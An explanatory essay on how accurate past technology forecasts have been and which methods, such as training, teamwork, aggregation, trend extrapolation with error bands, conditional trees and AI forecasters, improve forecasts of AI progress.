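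Fye and colleagues examined nine features of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. The study used 310 forecasts, and a follow-up with 1,055 also found that forecasts were more accurate when they used numerical trends or covered short horizons, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

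Open Philanthropy then commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from spacecraft to population. They could check 435 of them, and 35% of those passed the same 30% rule. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

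| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trend analysis with numbers | 80 | 48% |
| Trend analysis without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgement | 61 | 16% |

This ranking may partly reflect differences between the reports, not just between the forecasting methods. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, and all the trend analysis without numbers came from one NASA report. Success rates ranged from 20% to 68% across the three reports that analysed trends with numbers.

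Mullins concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time, but expert judgement succeeded 17% of the time after the removal of extreme cases. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, so the lack of such a result is not evidence that the method was better. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, also finds its model of a random guess unconvincing (Muehlhauser, 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*).

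Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and economic forecasts 18%. Success rates were almost the same at ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%). But under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast has a six-year window and a thirty-year forecast has an 18-year window, so similar success rates don't mean that distant forecasts were equally precise. The long-range results are also much better than the 14% in the earlier study. Open Philanthropy chose the reports partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the difference.

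#### Too early or too late?

Both studies found that forecasters' predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late. The forecasters could still have had a general bias, because timing errors can be measured only for events that happened. Suppose someone in 1980 predicts five inventions for 2000. Two arrive in 1995, two in 2005, and one never arrives. The average error for the four that arrived is zero, although the forecaster expected one invention too many.

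Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, only 236 had a timing error. Including the events that never happened would shift the balance towards overoptimism. The expert forecasts erred in both directions. Only 19 of the 58 predicted events had happened, but those came on average six years earlier than the experts had predicted.

### Why did military forecasts score so well?

Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit for those that were partly right. The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about information technology were therefore again more accurate,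 this time in a different field and period.

The overall average is far above the 14% in Fye and colleagues' study, largely because the scoring was more generous. A technology counted if, by 2020, any country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. A system that appeared in 2001 received full credit, whereas it would have been rejected under the 30% rule as more than a decade too early. The scoring was stricter in one respect, because Kott and Perconti removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the forecasts. They also acknowledge that they didn't count important technologies the forecasters had missed, although they consider failing to predict such technologies just as serious.

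### How lenient scoring makes futurists look accurate

Scoring is even more subjective when a prediction is vague. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Its accuracy depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the atmosphere would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is open to little interpretation.

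Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and the programmer Dan Luu reached very different conclusions about futurists, partly because they scored predictions differently. For Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, the company Arb Research collected predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and Karnofsky looked at those that reached at least 30 years ahead. Because the three were famous for their stories, choosing them did not favor people whose predictions had come true.

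| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate if ambiguous cases are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also graded the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). On predictions graded 4 or 5, Asimov was right 48% of the time, Clarke 58% and Heinlein 6%. Asimov's successes included a 1964 prediction that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. Karnofsky concludes that past futurists were often overconfident, but that many of their interesting predictions were reasonably likely to come true.

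Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found success rates of 7% for Ray Kurzweil, 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague, too distant or too few to score. An admirer of Kurzweil had claimed an 86% success rate for him, citing the same list of predictions that Luu scored.

Luu describes two ways a futurist can build an undeserved reputation. One way is to make vague predictions and claim success when anything similar happens. For example, some people credit the inventor Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he expected an accounting system that treated wealth as energy. Bitcoin uses energy but otherwise has little in common with his proposal. The other way is to make many predictions and mention only the successes. Someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right has a success rate of 4%, but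 can publish an impressive list of 20.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. Volunteers had rated 105 of them on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky counted "weakly true" ratings as true, and false ratings still outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Luu objects that a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written. A reply, *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, shows that the results depend heavily on how the volunteers' ratings are combined.

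| Rule for counting a prediction as true | Predictions that pass, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average rating below 1.5 | 3 |
| Median rating of 1 | 6 |
| Average rating below 2 | 8 |
| Most common rating of 1 | 14 |

According to the reply, the strictest rule gives too much weight to a few unusual ratings. For a prediction about cochlear implants, the most common rating was 1 but the average was about 2.5, probably because people disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant. Scorers using similar rules can also disagree. When Jonny Spicer had a language model rescore an article by Asimov, its scores agreed with Arb's on seven of ten matched predictions and were generally harsher (Spicer, *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*).

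Luu's standard is better for someone who must act on the exact claim, such as an investor who needs a product to exist by a certain year. Karnofsky's is reasonable for judging whether a broad vision of the future contained useful information. But a success rate means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the predictions were, and Muehlhauser points out that there is rarely a simple poll or trend to compare old forecasts with.

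Luu also found some accurate forecasters, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who was right about half the time. They knew their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes. This evidence is weaker than the results for the futurists because Luu chose these forecasters from memory and Yegge mostly made forecasts only five to ten years ahead.

### How often does technology jump ahead of its trend?

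Forecasters may miss a technology because progress itself is irregular. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous Progress Investigation* looked for sudden jumps in 37 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump in years = (new record − level the trend predicted) / earlier progress per year

Suppose the world's longest bridge has been getting 5 metres longer each year, and the trend predicts 500 metres for this year. If a new bridge spans 1,000 metres, it exceeds the trend by 500 metres, a jump equal to 100 years of progress at the previous rate. For exponential trends, the calculation uses logarithms.

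AI Impacts found ten events that clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain jumps. The ten included the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, and nuclear weapons in 1945.

The first nuclear weapons increased explosive energy per kilogram by roughly as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Gunpowder releases about half as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and the best chemical explosives of the early 1940s released about 1.7 times as much as TNT, a 3.4-fold improvement in around 1,100 years. The Nagasaki bomb released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT, a further improvement of about 2,600-fold, which equals 6.4 successive improvements of 3.4-fold. AI Impacts also estimates around 7,000 years. But the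 first bombs were extremely expensive, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

Large jumps are rare in any given technology in any given year. The researchers found ten in 37 trends, but they deliberately included cases where people suspected a jump, and many of the trends covered long periods. Someone who assumes that trends will continue will usually be right, but will occasionally make a very large error.

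### Nuclear fission and nuclear fusion

Forecasts of nuclear power include both a famous underestimate and a famous overestimate. In September 1933, Rutherford dismissed useful atomic power as "moonshine", and Clarke later cited this as a failure of imagination. Physicists already knew that nuclear reactions could release millions of times more energy per atom than burning fuel does. But they produced these reactions by firing particles at atoms, and Rutherford was right about that method. Very few particles hit a nucleus, so the equipment used far more energy than it produced.

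However, James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. After reading about Rutherford's speech, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a reaction might sustain itself if each neutron released more neutrons. He did not know which element would work, and nobody discovered uranium fission until December 1938. A well-informed forecaster in 1933 could reasonably have thought atomic power was unlikely within a decade, but had no good reason to put the probability near zero. By spring 1939, physicists knew that fission released extra neutrons, so forecasters should have given it a much higher probability. The first reactor ran in December 1942.

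Forecasters made the opposite mistake about fusion, which joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. In 1960 Clarke predicted huge factories running on cheap fusion power, perhaps before the end of the century. Karnofsky lists this prediction as a miss. These hopes had some basis, since fission had gone from discovery to a working reactor in four years and the hydrogen bomb had shown that fusion could release enormous energy.

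Forecasters also had evidence that fusion would be difficult. In 1957 the British engineer John Lawson published a calculation of how hot and dense the fuel had to be, and for how long, to produce useful power. Experiments at the time fell short by a factor of many thousands. In 1958 British scientists announced signs of fusion in a machine called ZETA, but withdrew the claim within months. A careful forecaster in 1960 could have concluded that fusion was possible but that no trend showed when it would become practical. Even in 1997, the best experiment of its kind produced only 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

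Governments spent less on fusion than the planners had asked for, as its supporters can fairly point out, but a forecast of when a technology will arrive has to account for its funding too. Demand can also be a problem. Kay notes that automated department stores were technically feasible by 1998, but people did not want them. *Futurism's Track Record* likewise separates the question of whether a technology is feasible from whether a working prototype succeeds commercially.

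### Would a taste for novelty have helped?

People who remember only Rutherford's mistake will conclude that forecasters should be more willing to expect new technologies to succeed, because they have probably forgotten the predicted technologies that never arrived and the sceptics who correctly dismissed them. For example, few people can name anyone who doubted that humans would hibernate by 2000. Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on such anecdotes, with one side listing predictions that look prescient and the other listing embarrassing failures.

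Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposed inventions and are right about 90 of them. If later books mention eight of the ten mistakes but only two of the correct dismissals, readers will think the experts were wrong 80% of the time instead of 10%. The same selection can make visionaries look more accurate than they were. In 2014 newspapers celebrated the accuracy of Asimov's 1964 predictions, but his success rate in Arb's wider collection of his predictions was 44%. One remedy is to publish dated predictions and keep scoring all of them, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks does for self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight. Brooks also lists developments he failed to predict.

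Kahn and Wiener's list gives a fairer test than remembered cases, because Albright assessed every item on it. Suppose an enthusiast gave each of the hundred innovations a 90% chance and a sceptic gave each a 10% chance. With 45 successes, the enthusiast's Brier score would be 0.45 and the sceptic's 0.37, where lower is better. Someone who gave every innovation a 50% chance would have beaten both, with 0.25.

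Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found something similar in an older set of American predictions. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of change were about as accurate as predictions of continuity. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, too, the experts' tendency to expect more change made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

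Across these samples, being more willing to believe in new technologies would not have made forecasts more accurate overall, though it would have helped with computing and communication, where performance kept improving and costs kept falling. AI has much in common with those fields, which is a reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously. But computing forecasters were sometimes far too hopeful about AI. The 1964 report that supplied nearly all of Mullins's expert forecasts predicted "high-IQ machines" by 2000, which was decades too early.

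## Which methods make technology forecasts more accurate?

Some methods reliably improve forecasts, but neither enthusiasm for new technology nor distrust of it does. Researchers have tested most of these methods on questions about elections, wars and treaties that would be settled within months. Some of the gains should carry over to AI timelines, while others depend on conditions that AI forecasting often lacks.

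### Training, teams and selection

The strongest experiments come from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In 2011 the group randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute probability course that taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, some saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some discussed the questions in online teams of up to 25.

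In the second year, the group also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters into five teams of 12. These were the first superforecasters. The table shows second-year Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so an answer of 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
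|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the error scores of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork lowered untrained people's error scores by 18%. Superforecasters' error scores were 32% lower than those of trained teams. The project repeated the training experiment in all four years of the tournament and found gains of 6% to 12%, which are large for less than an hour of training.

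The superforecasters' advantage is harder to interpret, because the project chose them for their results instead of assigning them at random. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. Their scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, so their first-year success wasn't just luck. The traits that *The psychology of intelligence analysis* links to accuracy, such as reasoning ability and open-mindedness, only weakly predict who will do well, so a track record is the better basis for selection.

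#### Less noise rather than less bias

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the tournament's data to work out why these methods helped. They divided forecasting error into three parts.

- Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low.
- Missing information is relevant evidence that the forecaster hasn't used.
- Noise is variation in forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome.

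Suppose someone has to predict whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. If they learn the result of the first toss, they should change their forecast to 50% for heads or 0% for tails, and that variation reflects information. If they change it after hearing about an unrelated toss, the variation is noise, which makes the forecast less accurate even though the errors cancel out on average.

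The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement in Brier scores 30 days before the questions closed.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained people in teams and alone | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters and trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters and untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

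Noise reduction accounts for about half of the gap between superforecasters and untrained individuals. It also accounts for nearly all of the gain from training, although the project designed the course to correct biases. One plausible explanation is that a base rate gives people a fixed starting point, so their forecasts vary less. These results depend on a statistical model that counts any unexplained variation as noise, and some of it could be systematic error that the model missed. Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated and experimental data, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

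AI forecasts are also noisy, as the large effects of question format show, so training and teamwork should help with them too. But their bias may run in the opposite direction from that of geopolitical forecasts. In the geopolitical tournament, the status quo changed on only about 19% of questions, and most groups gave change too high a probability, though superforecasters had almost no bias. On the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave change far too low a probability. Forecasters who earned excellent records on questions where the status quo usually held may have learned a habit that works badly on AI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) also describes superforecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

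### Combining forecasts

Averaging is the cheapest way to reduce noise. If everyone's errors are independent except for a bias they all share, the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is:

shared bias² + (individual noise² / n)

Suppose a group's forecasts are 20 percentage points too low on average, and each forecast also has independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. One person's forecast has an expected squared error of 400 + 400 = 800. The average of 25 people's forecasts has an expected squared error of 400 + 16 = 416. Adding more forecasters can reduce only the 16, because the 400 comes from the bias they share.

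Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues confirm in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and extract more information. In an example from *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a group of 12 AI models was about as accurate as 925 human forecasters on 31 yes-or-no questions, but its average forecast was significantly above 50%. The models apparently shared a tendency to answer "yes", which averaging could not remove.

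Human teams can share a mistake too. In September 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

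#### Which average?

The usual ways of averaging can give quite different results. Suppose three people give AGI by 2035 a probability of 2%, 10% and 50%.

- The mean is 21%.
- The median is 10%.
- The geometric mean of the odds gives 12%. The odds are 2:98, 10:90 and 50:50, or 0.020, 0.111 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.131, which is a probability of 12%.

The median is the safest choice when some answers may be typing errors or misreadings, because one absurd number hardly affects it. Taking the geometric mean of the odds makes better use of the difference between a 2% forecast and a 0.1% forecast, but a single answer of 0% makes the whole result 0%. The median is a sensible default when there are many forecasters of ordinary skill. In the 2022 tournament, it did much better than a typical individual but failed to beat a simple trend.

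#### Extremising

Averages tend to be too cautious when people know different things. Suppose Rosa, Sven and Tara each start at 50% on whether a company will release a new model by June. Each then learns an independent fact that the others don't know, which raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all three facts would multiply the three odds of 7:3 together and reach 93%.

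Extremising corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%:

extremised probability = p^a / [p^a + (1 − p)^a]

Here p is the average forecast and a is a number above 1. The formula multiplies the log-odds by a, so a forecast of 50% is unchanged. With a = 2.5, 70% becomes 89% and 10% becomes 0.4%. The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm in the tournament's first two years used a transformation of this kind. It also gave more weight to better forecasters and recent forecasts.

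Extremising is a mistake if Rosa, Sven and Tara all reached 70% by reading the same article, because they have only one piece of evidence between them and their combined forecast should stay at 70%. If the article was wrong, extremising makes their error worse. Teams that have already shared what they know should therefore need less extremising than people working alone.

AI forecasters often rely on the same benchmark graphs, the same few reports and the same assumptions about whether progress will slow. The table shows how extremising would have changed the probabilities that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave to the results AI actually achieved.

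| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | After extremising (a = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 0.34% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.17% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 3.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.009% |

The average logarithmic penalty rises from 2.6 to 6.2. The olympiad forecast, which was already poor, falls from about 1 in 43 to about 1 in 12,000.

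*Partial Information Framework* (2015) suggests removing bias from forecasts before combining them. An organiser could raise everyone's probability of rapid AI progress by the amount past forecasts were too low. That amount is hard to estimate from a few benchmark results that all depend on the same models. An organiser who isn't sure of the correction can at least avoid extremising the average.

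### Extending trends with error bands

Forecasting from measured trends offers some protection against a group's shared bias. In Mullins's study, quantitative trend analysis did much better than expert judgement, although the two sets of forecasts came from different reports. Studies of technology costs provide a cleaner comparison because researchers can apply several methods to the same data.

The engineer Theodore Wright noticed in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number ever built doubled. Wright's law generalises this:

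cost = c × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings reduce it to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original level. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law on 62 technologies by using earlier data to forecast later data. It did slightly better than a version of Moore's law in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. The two often give nearly the same forecast because production tends to grow exponentially.

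A trend line alone doesn't show how wrong it might be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used data on 53 technologies to estimate how forecast errors grow with time. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. The typical size of the forecast error is then:

K × √(t + t²/m)

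K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The t under the root represents future shocks, and the t²/m represents uncertainty about the underlying rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches.

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by 10% a year and K is 0.15. The central forecast for ten years from now is 35% of today's cost. With 25 years of data, the typical error is a factor of 1.75, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the true cost will be between 20% and 61% of today's. With only five years of data, the factor is 2.3 and the range widens to 15% to 79%. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows for shocks that persist from one year to the next, which widens the ranges further.

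In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared past forecasts of the 2019 costs of several energy technologies, some from trend-based models and some from experts. The models were more accurate. Experts generally gave narrower ranges, and actual costs fell outside them more often. But nearly all the forecasts from both groups underestimated how far costs would fall. Trend-based models reduced this error but did not eliminate it, possibly because government support and growing markets had changed how fast costs fell.

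These results only partly transfer to AI. Prices of solar panels or computer chips mean the same thing every year, while AI researchers keep replacing their benchmarks as models master them. AI records are also short (METR's time horizon series starts in 2019), so Farmer and Lafond's formula implies wide ranges for anything more than a few years ahead. A cost curve also describes a product that already exists, so it can't show when someone will first build AGI. The method works much better for forecasting benchmark scores, prices and computing power than for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

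#### Log-odds for benchmark scores

Forecasters can extend a benchmark trend in percentage points, by adding the same number of points every year, or in log-odds, by multiplying the odds of a correct answer by the same factor every year. Suppose the best score on a test rose from 2% to 6% in the past year. The odds then rose from 2:98 to 6:94, a factor of 3.13.

| Years from now | Adding 4 points a year | Multiplying the odds by 3.13 a year |
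|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 14% | 38% |
| 3 | 18% | 66% |

Extending a trend in AI benchmark scores by percentage points soon gives a very different forecast from extending it in log-odds. Adding percentage points gives the lower forecast when scores are low but the higher one near the top of the scale, where it can even exceed 100%. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% at the end of 2024 to 74.5% in mid-2025. Repeating that gain over the next half-year gives 94% in percentage points and 87% in log-odds. The actual score was 80.9%, so both forecasts were too high, but the log-odds forecast was closer.

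Extrapolating log-odds would have predicted FrontierMath scores well from one starting point and badly from another, so the method isn't reliable enough to treat as a law. Faulty questions in some tests can also keep scores well below 100%. Still, the method avoids one of the mistakes that Todd blames for his low forecasts, and the calculation takes only a few minutes.

### Breaking a question into parts

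Nobody can check a forecast of AGI by 2040 for a long time, but some events that would make AGI by then more likely are only two or three years away. A conditional forecast gives a probability assuming another event happens. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with arranging such forecasts in "conditional trees", in which each branch represents an early event that does or doesn't happen. It interviewed 24 people to find informative questions about the risks of advanced AI.

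Uma, for example, thinks she would learn a lot about AGI from two early events: AI reliably completing month-long software projects by the end of 2028, and a large company running a whole department with AI alone by the end of 2030.

| Month-long projects by 2028? | AI-run department by 2030? | Probability of this branch | AGI by 2040 on this branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 30% | 30% |
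| No | Yes | 5% | 55% |
| No | No | 45% | 5% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives Uma a forecast of 30% for AGI by 2040. If she had previously said 60%, her estimates are inconsistent and at least one must change. The tree also commits her in advance to changing her forecast at the end of 2028, to 50% if AI completes the projects and to 10% if it doesn't. This makes it harder for her to explain away an unwelcome result.

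The method is meant to find useful questions, and nobody yet knows whether it makes forecasts for 2040 more accurate. A conditional forecast is also easy to mistake for a forecast of cause and effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election. The economy might be worse after one party wins because an existing downturn helped it win, not because its policies did harm. Similarly, a catastrophe might be more likely in worlds where governments restrict AI, even if the restrictions themselves aren't dangerous, because governments tend to act after frightening incidents.

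#### Multiplying too many steps

Some forecasters list everything that must happen and multiply the probabilities. In August 2015 Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each, and got a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the method had a clear weakness because a candidate who survives the early stages has shown unusual strength and should have well above a 50% chance of surviving the later ones.

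AI forecasts face the same problem, because whatever lets AI overcome a shortage of training data may also help it overcome the next obstacle. Small errors also compound. Six steps with a 90% chance each have a combined probability of 53%, but with an 80% chance each, the total falls to 26%. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious at every step can therefore end up with about half the correct probability. The list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

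Adding up the probabilities of separate routes tends to cause the opposite error, an overestimate, because people judge a route more likely when it is described in detail. A forecaster can use both methods and compare the results. If a chain of requirements gives 5% and a list of routes gives 60%, neither figure deserves much trust, and the forecaster should look for the assumption that accounts for the difference. A forecast built from two or three clearly defined steps is usually more informative than one built from ten guesses.

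### AI forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, and used many of the same methods. The leading system on ForecastBench in July, built by the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It found no significant difference between the Cassi system and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.41). Cassi also ranked higher on questions from prediction platforms, the first time any AI had done so. These questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas ForecastBench's other questions concern data series such as share prices.

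The results from Metaculus are similar. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

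The same results show that adding more AI forecasters can make a team worse. A team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports a compatible finding from 113 questions in an earlier Metaculus tournament, where the best combinations contained systems that were individually accurate and made different mistakes.

#### Good Judgment's objections

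Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the announcement of parity. It objects to the age of the human forecasts, the lack of teamwork, and the questions themselves. Some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from standard data. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question, and one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

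Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions. The AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

A reanalysis partly supports the suspicion that entries copy market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices they had been given. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 on its index without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have scored about 71.

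But the superforecasters had also seen the prices. They scored 4.7 points above the price and the Cassi system scored 5.7 points above it. No other entry came as close to demonstrably beating the price. Copying the prices therefore doesn't explain why the best system matched the superforecasters. A stronger objection is that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026, but the Metaculus results, which compare people and AI on the same current questions, suggest that the new forecasts will not reveal a large gap.

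de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. In half an hour, a system can do work that would take a person a week, such as reading election results in Amharic. It can therefore use base rates and detailed analysis where a person would have to guess. AI forecasters are still sometimes overconfident, and they miss connections that people would notice.

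#### What AI forecasters haven't mastered

AI's parity with top superforecasters on short-range questions doesn't extend to every kind of forecast. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. For questions about cause and effect, the institute is using a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

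Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after the system submits forecasts, so the scores mostly reflect short-range forecasts. Good Judgment noted in spring 2026 that the benchmark's longer-range questions, which depend more on judgment, had not yet resolved. No AI system has a record of forecasting events 15 years ahead.

AI forecasters, like human ones, underestimate AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, solved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. AI forecasters learn from what people have written, and people have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it has, so agreement between human and AI forecasters is weak evidence that a forecast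 about AI is right.

### A procedure for forecasting AI

Someone making a forecast about AI could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Define the event.** State the ability or effect, the deadline and who will decide whether it has happened. Answer once by naming a probability for a fixed year and once by naming a year for a fixed probability. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, this choice moved the median date by 17 years.
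2. **Write down a base rate before reading any scenarios.** Trained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did better when they used comparison classes, and Tetlock's experts inflated their probabilities after imagining detailed futures. Try at least two reference classes, since Davidson's gave very different answers.
3. **Extend a measured trend.** Use log-odds for test scores and logarithms for costs or task lengths. Calculate the result with both the long-run rate and the recent one, because the LEAP panel's low forecasts for 2026 fit the long-run rate alone. Give a range that widens with time, as Farmer and Lafond's does.
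4. **Choose two or three early events that would change the forecast.** Give each a probability and make sure the conditional forecasts average to the overall one. Avoid long chains of guesses like the one that gave Trump a 2% chance.
5. **Collect independent forecasts, then discuss them.** Include people who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress, and choose them by their records where possible. Teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, but discussion before anyone has written down a number could make everyone share the same error.
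6. **Take the median and don't extremise it by default.** Extremising helps when forecasters know different things, but it would have made the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of AI benchmarks much worse.
7. **Use AI forecasters for research and for the early events.** They match skilled people on short-range questions. Don't rely on them for conditional questions or for the date of AGI, where they have no comparable record.
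8. **Publish the whole distribution, and revise it often.** Superforecasters updated their forecasts about five times as often as ordinary teams did. Score the early events when they resolve, and if the errors keep going in the same direction, move the later dates too.
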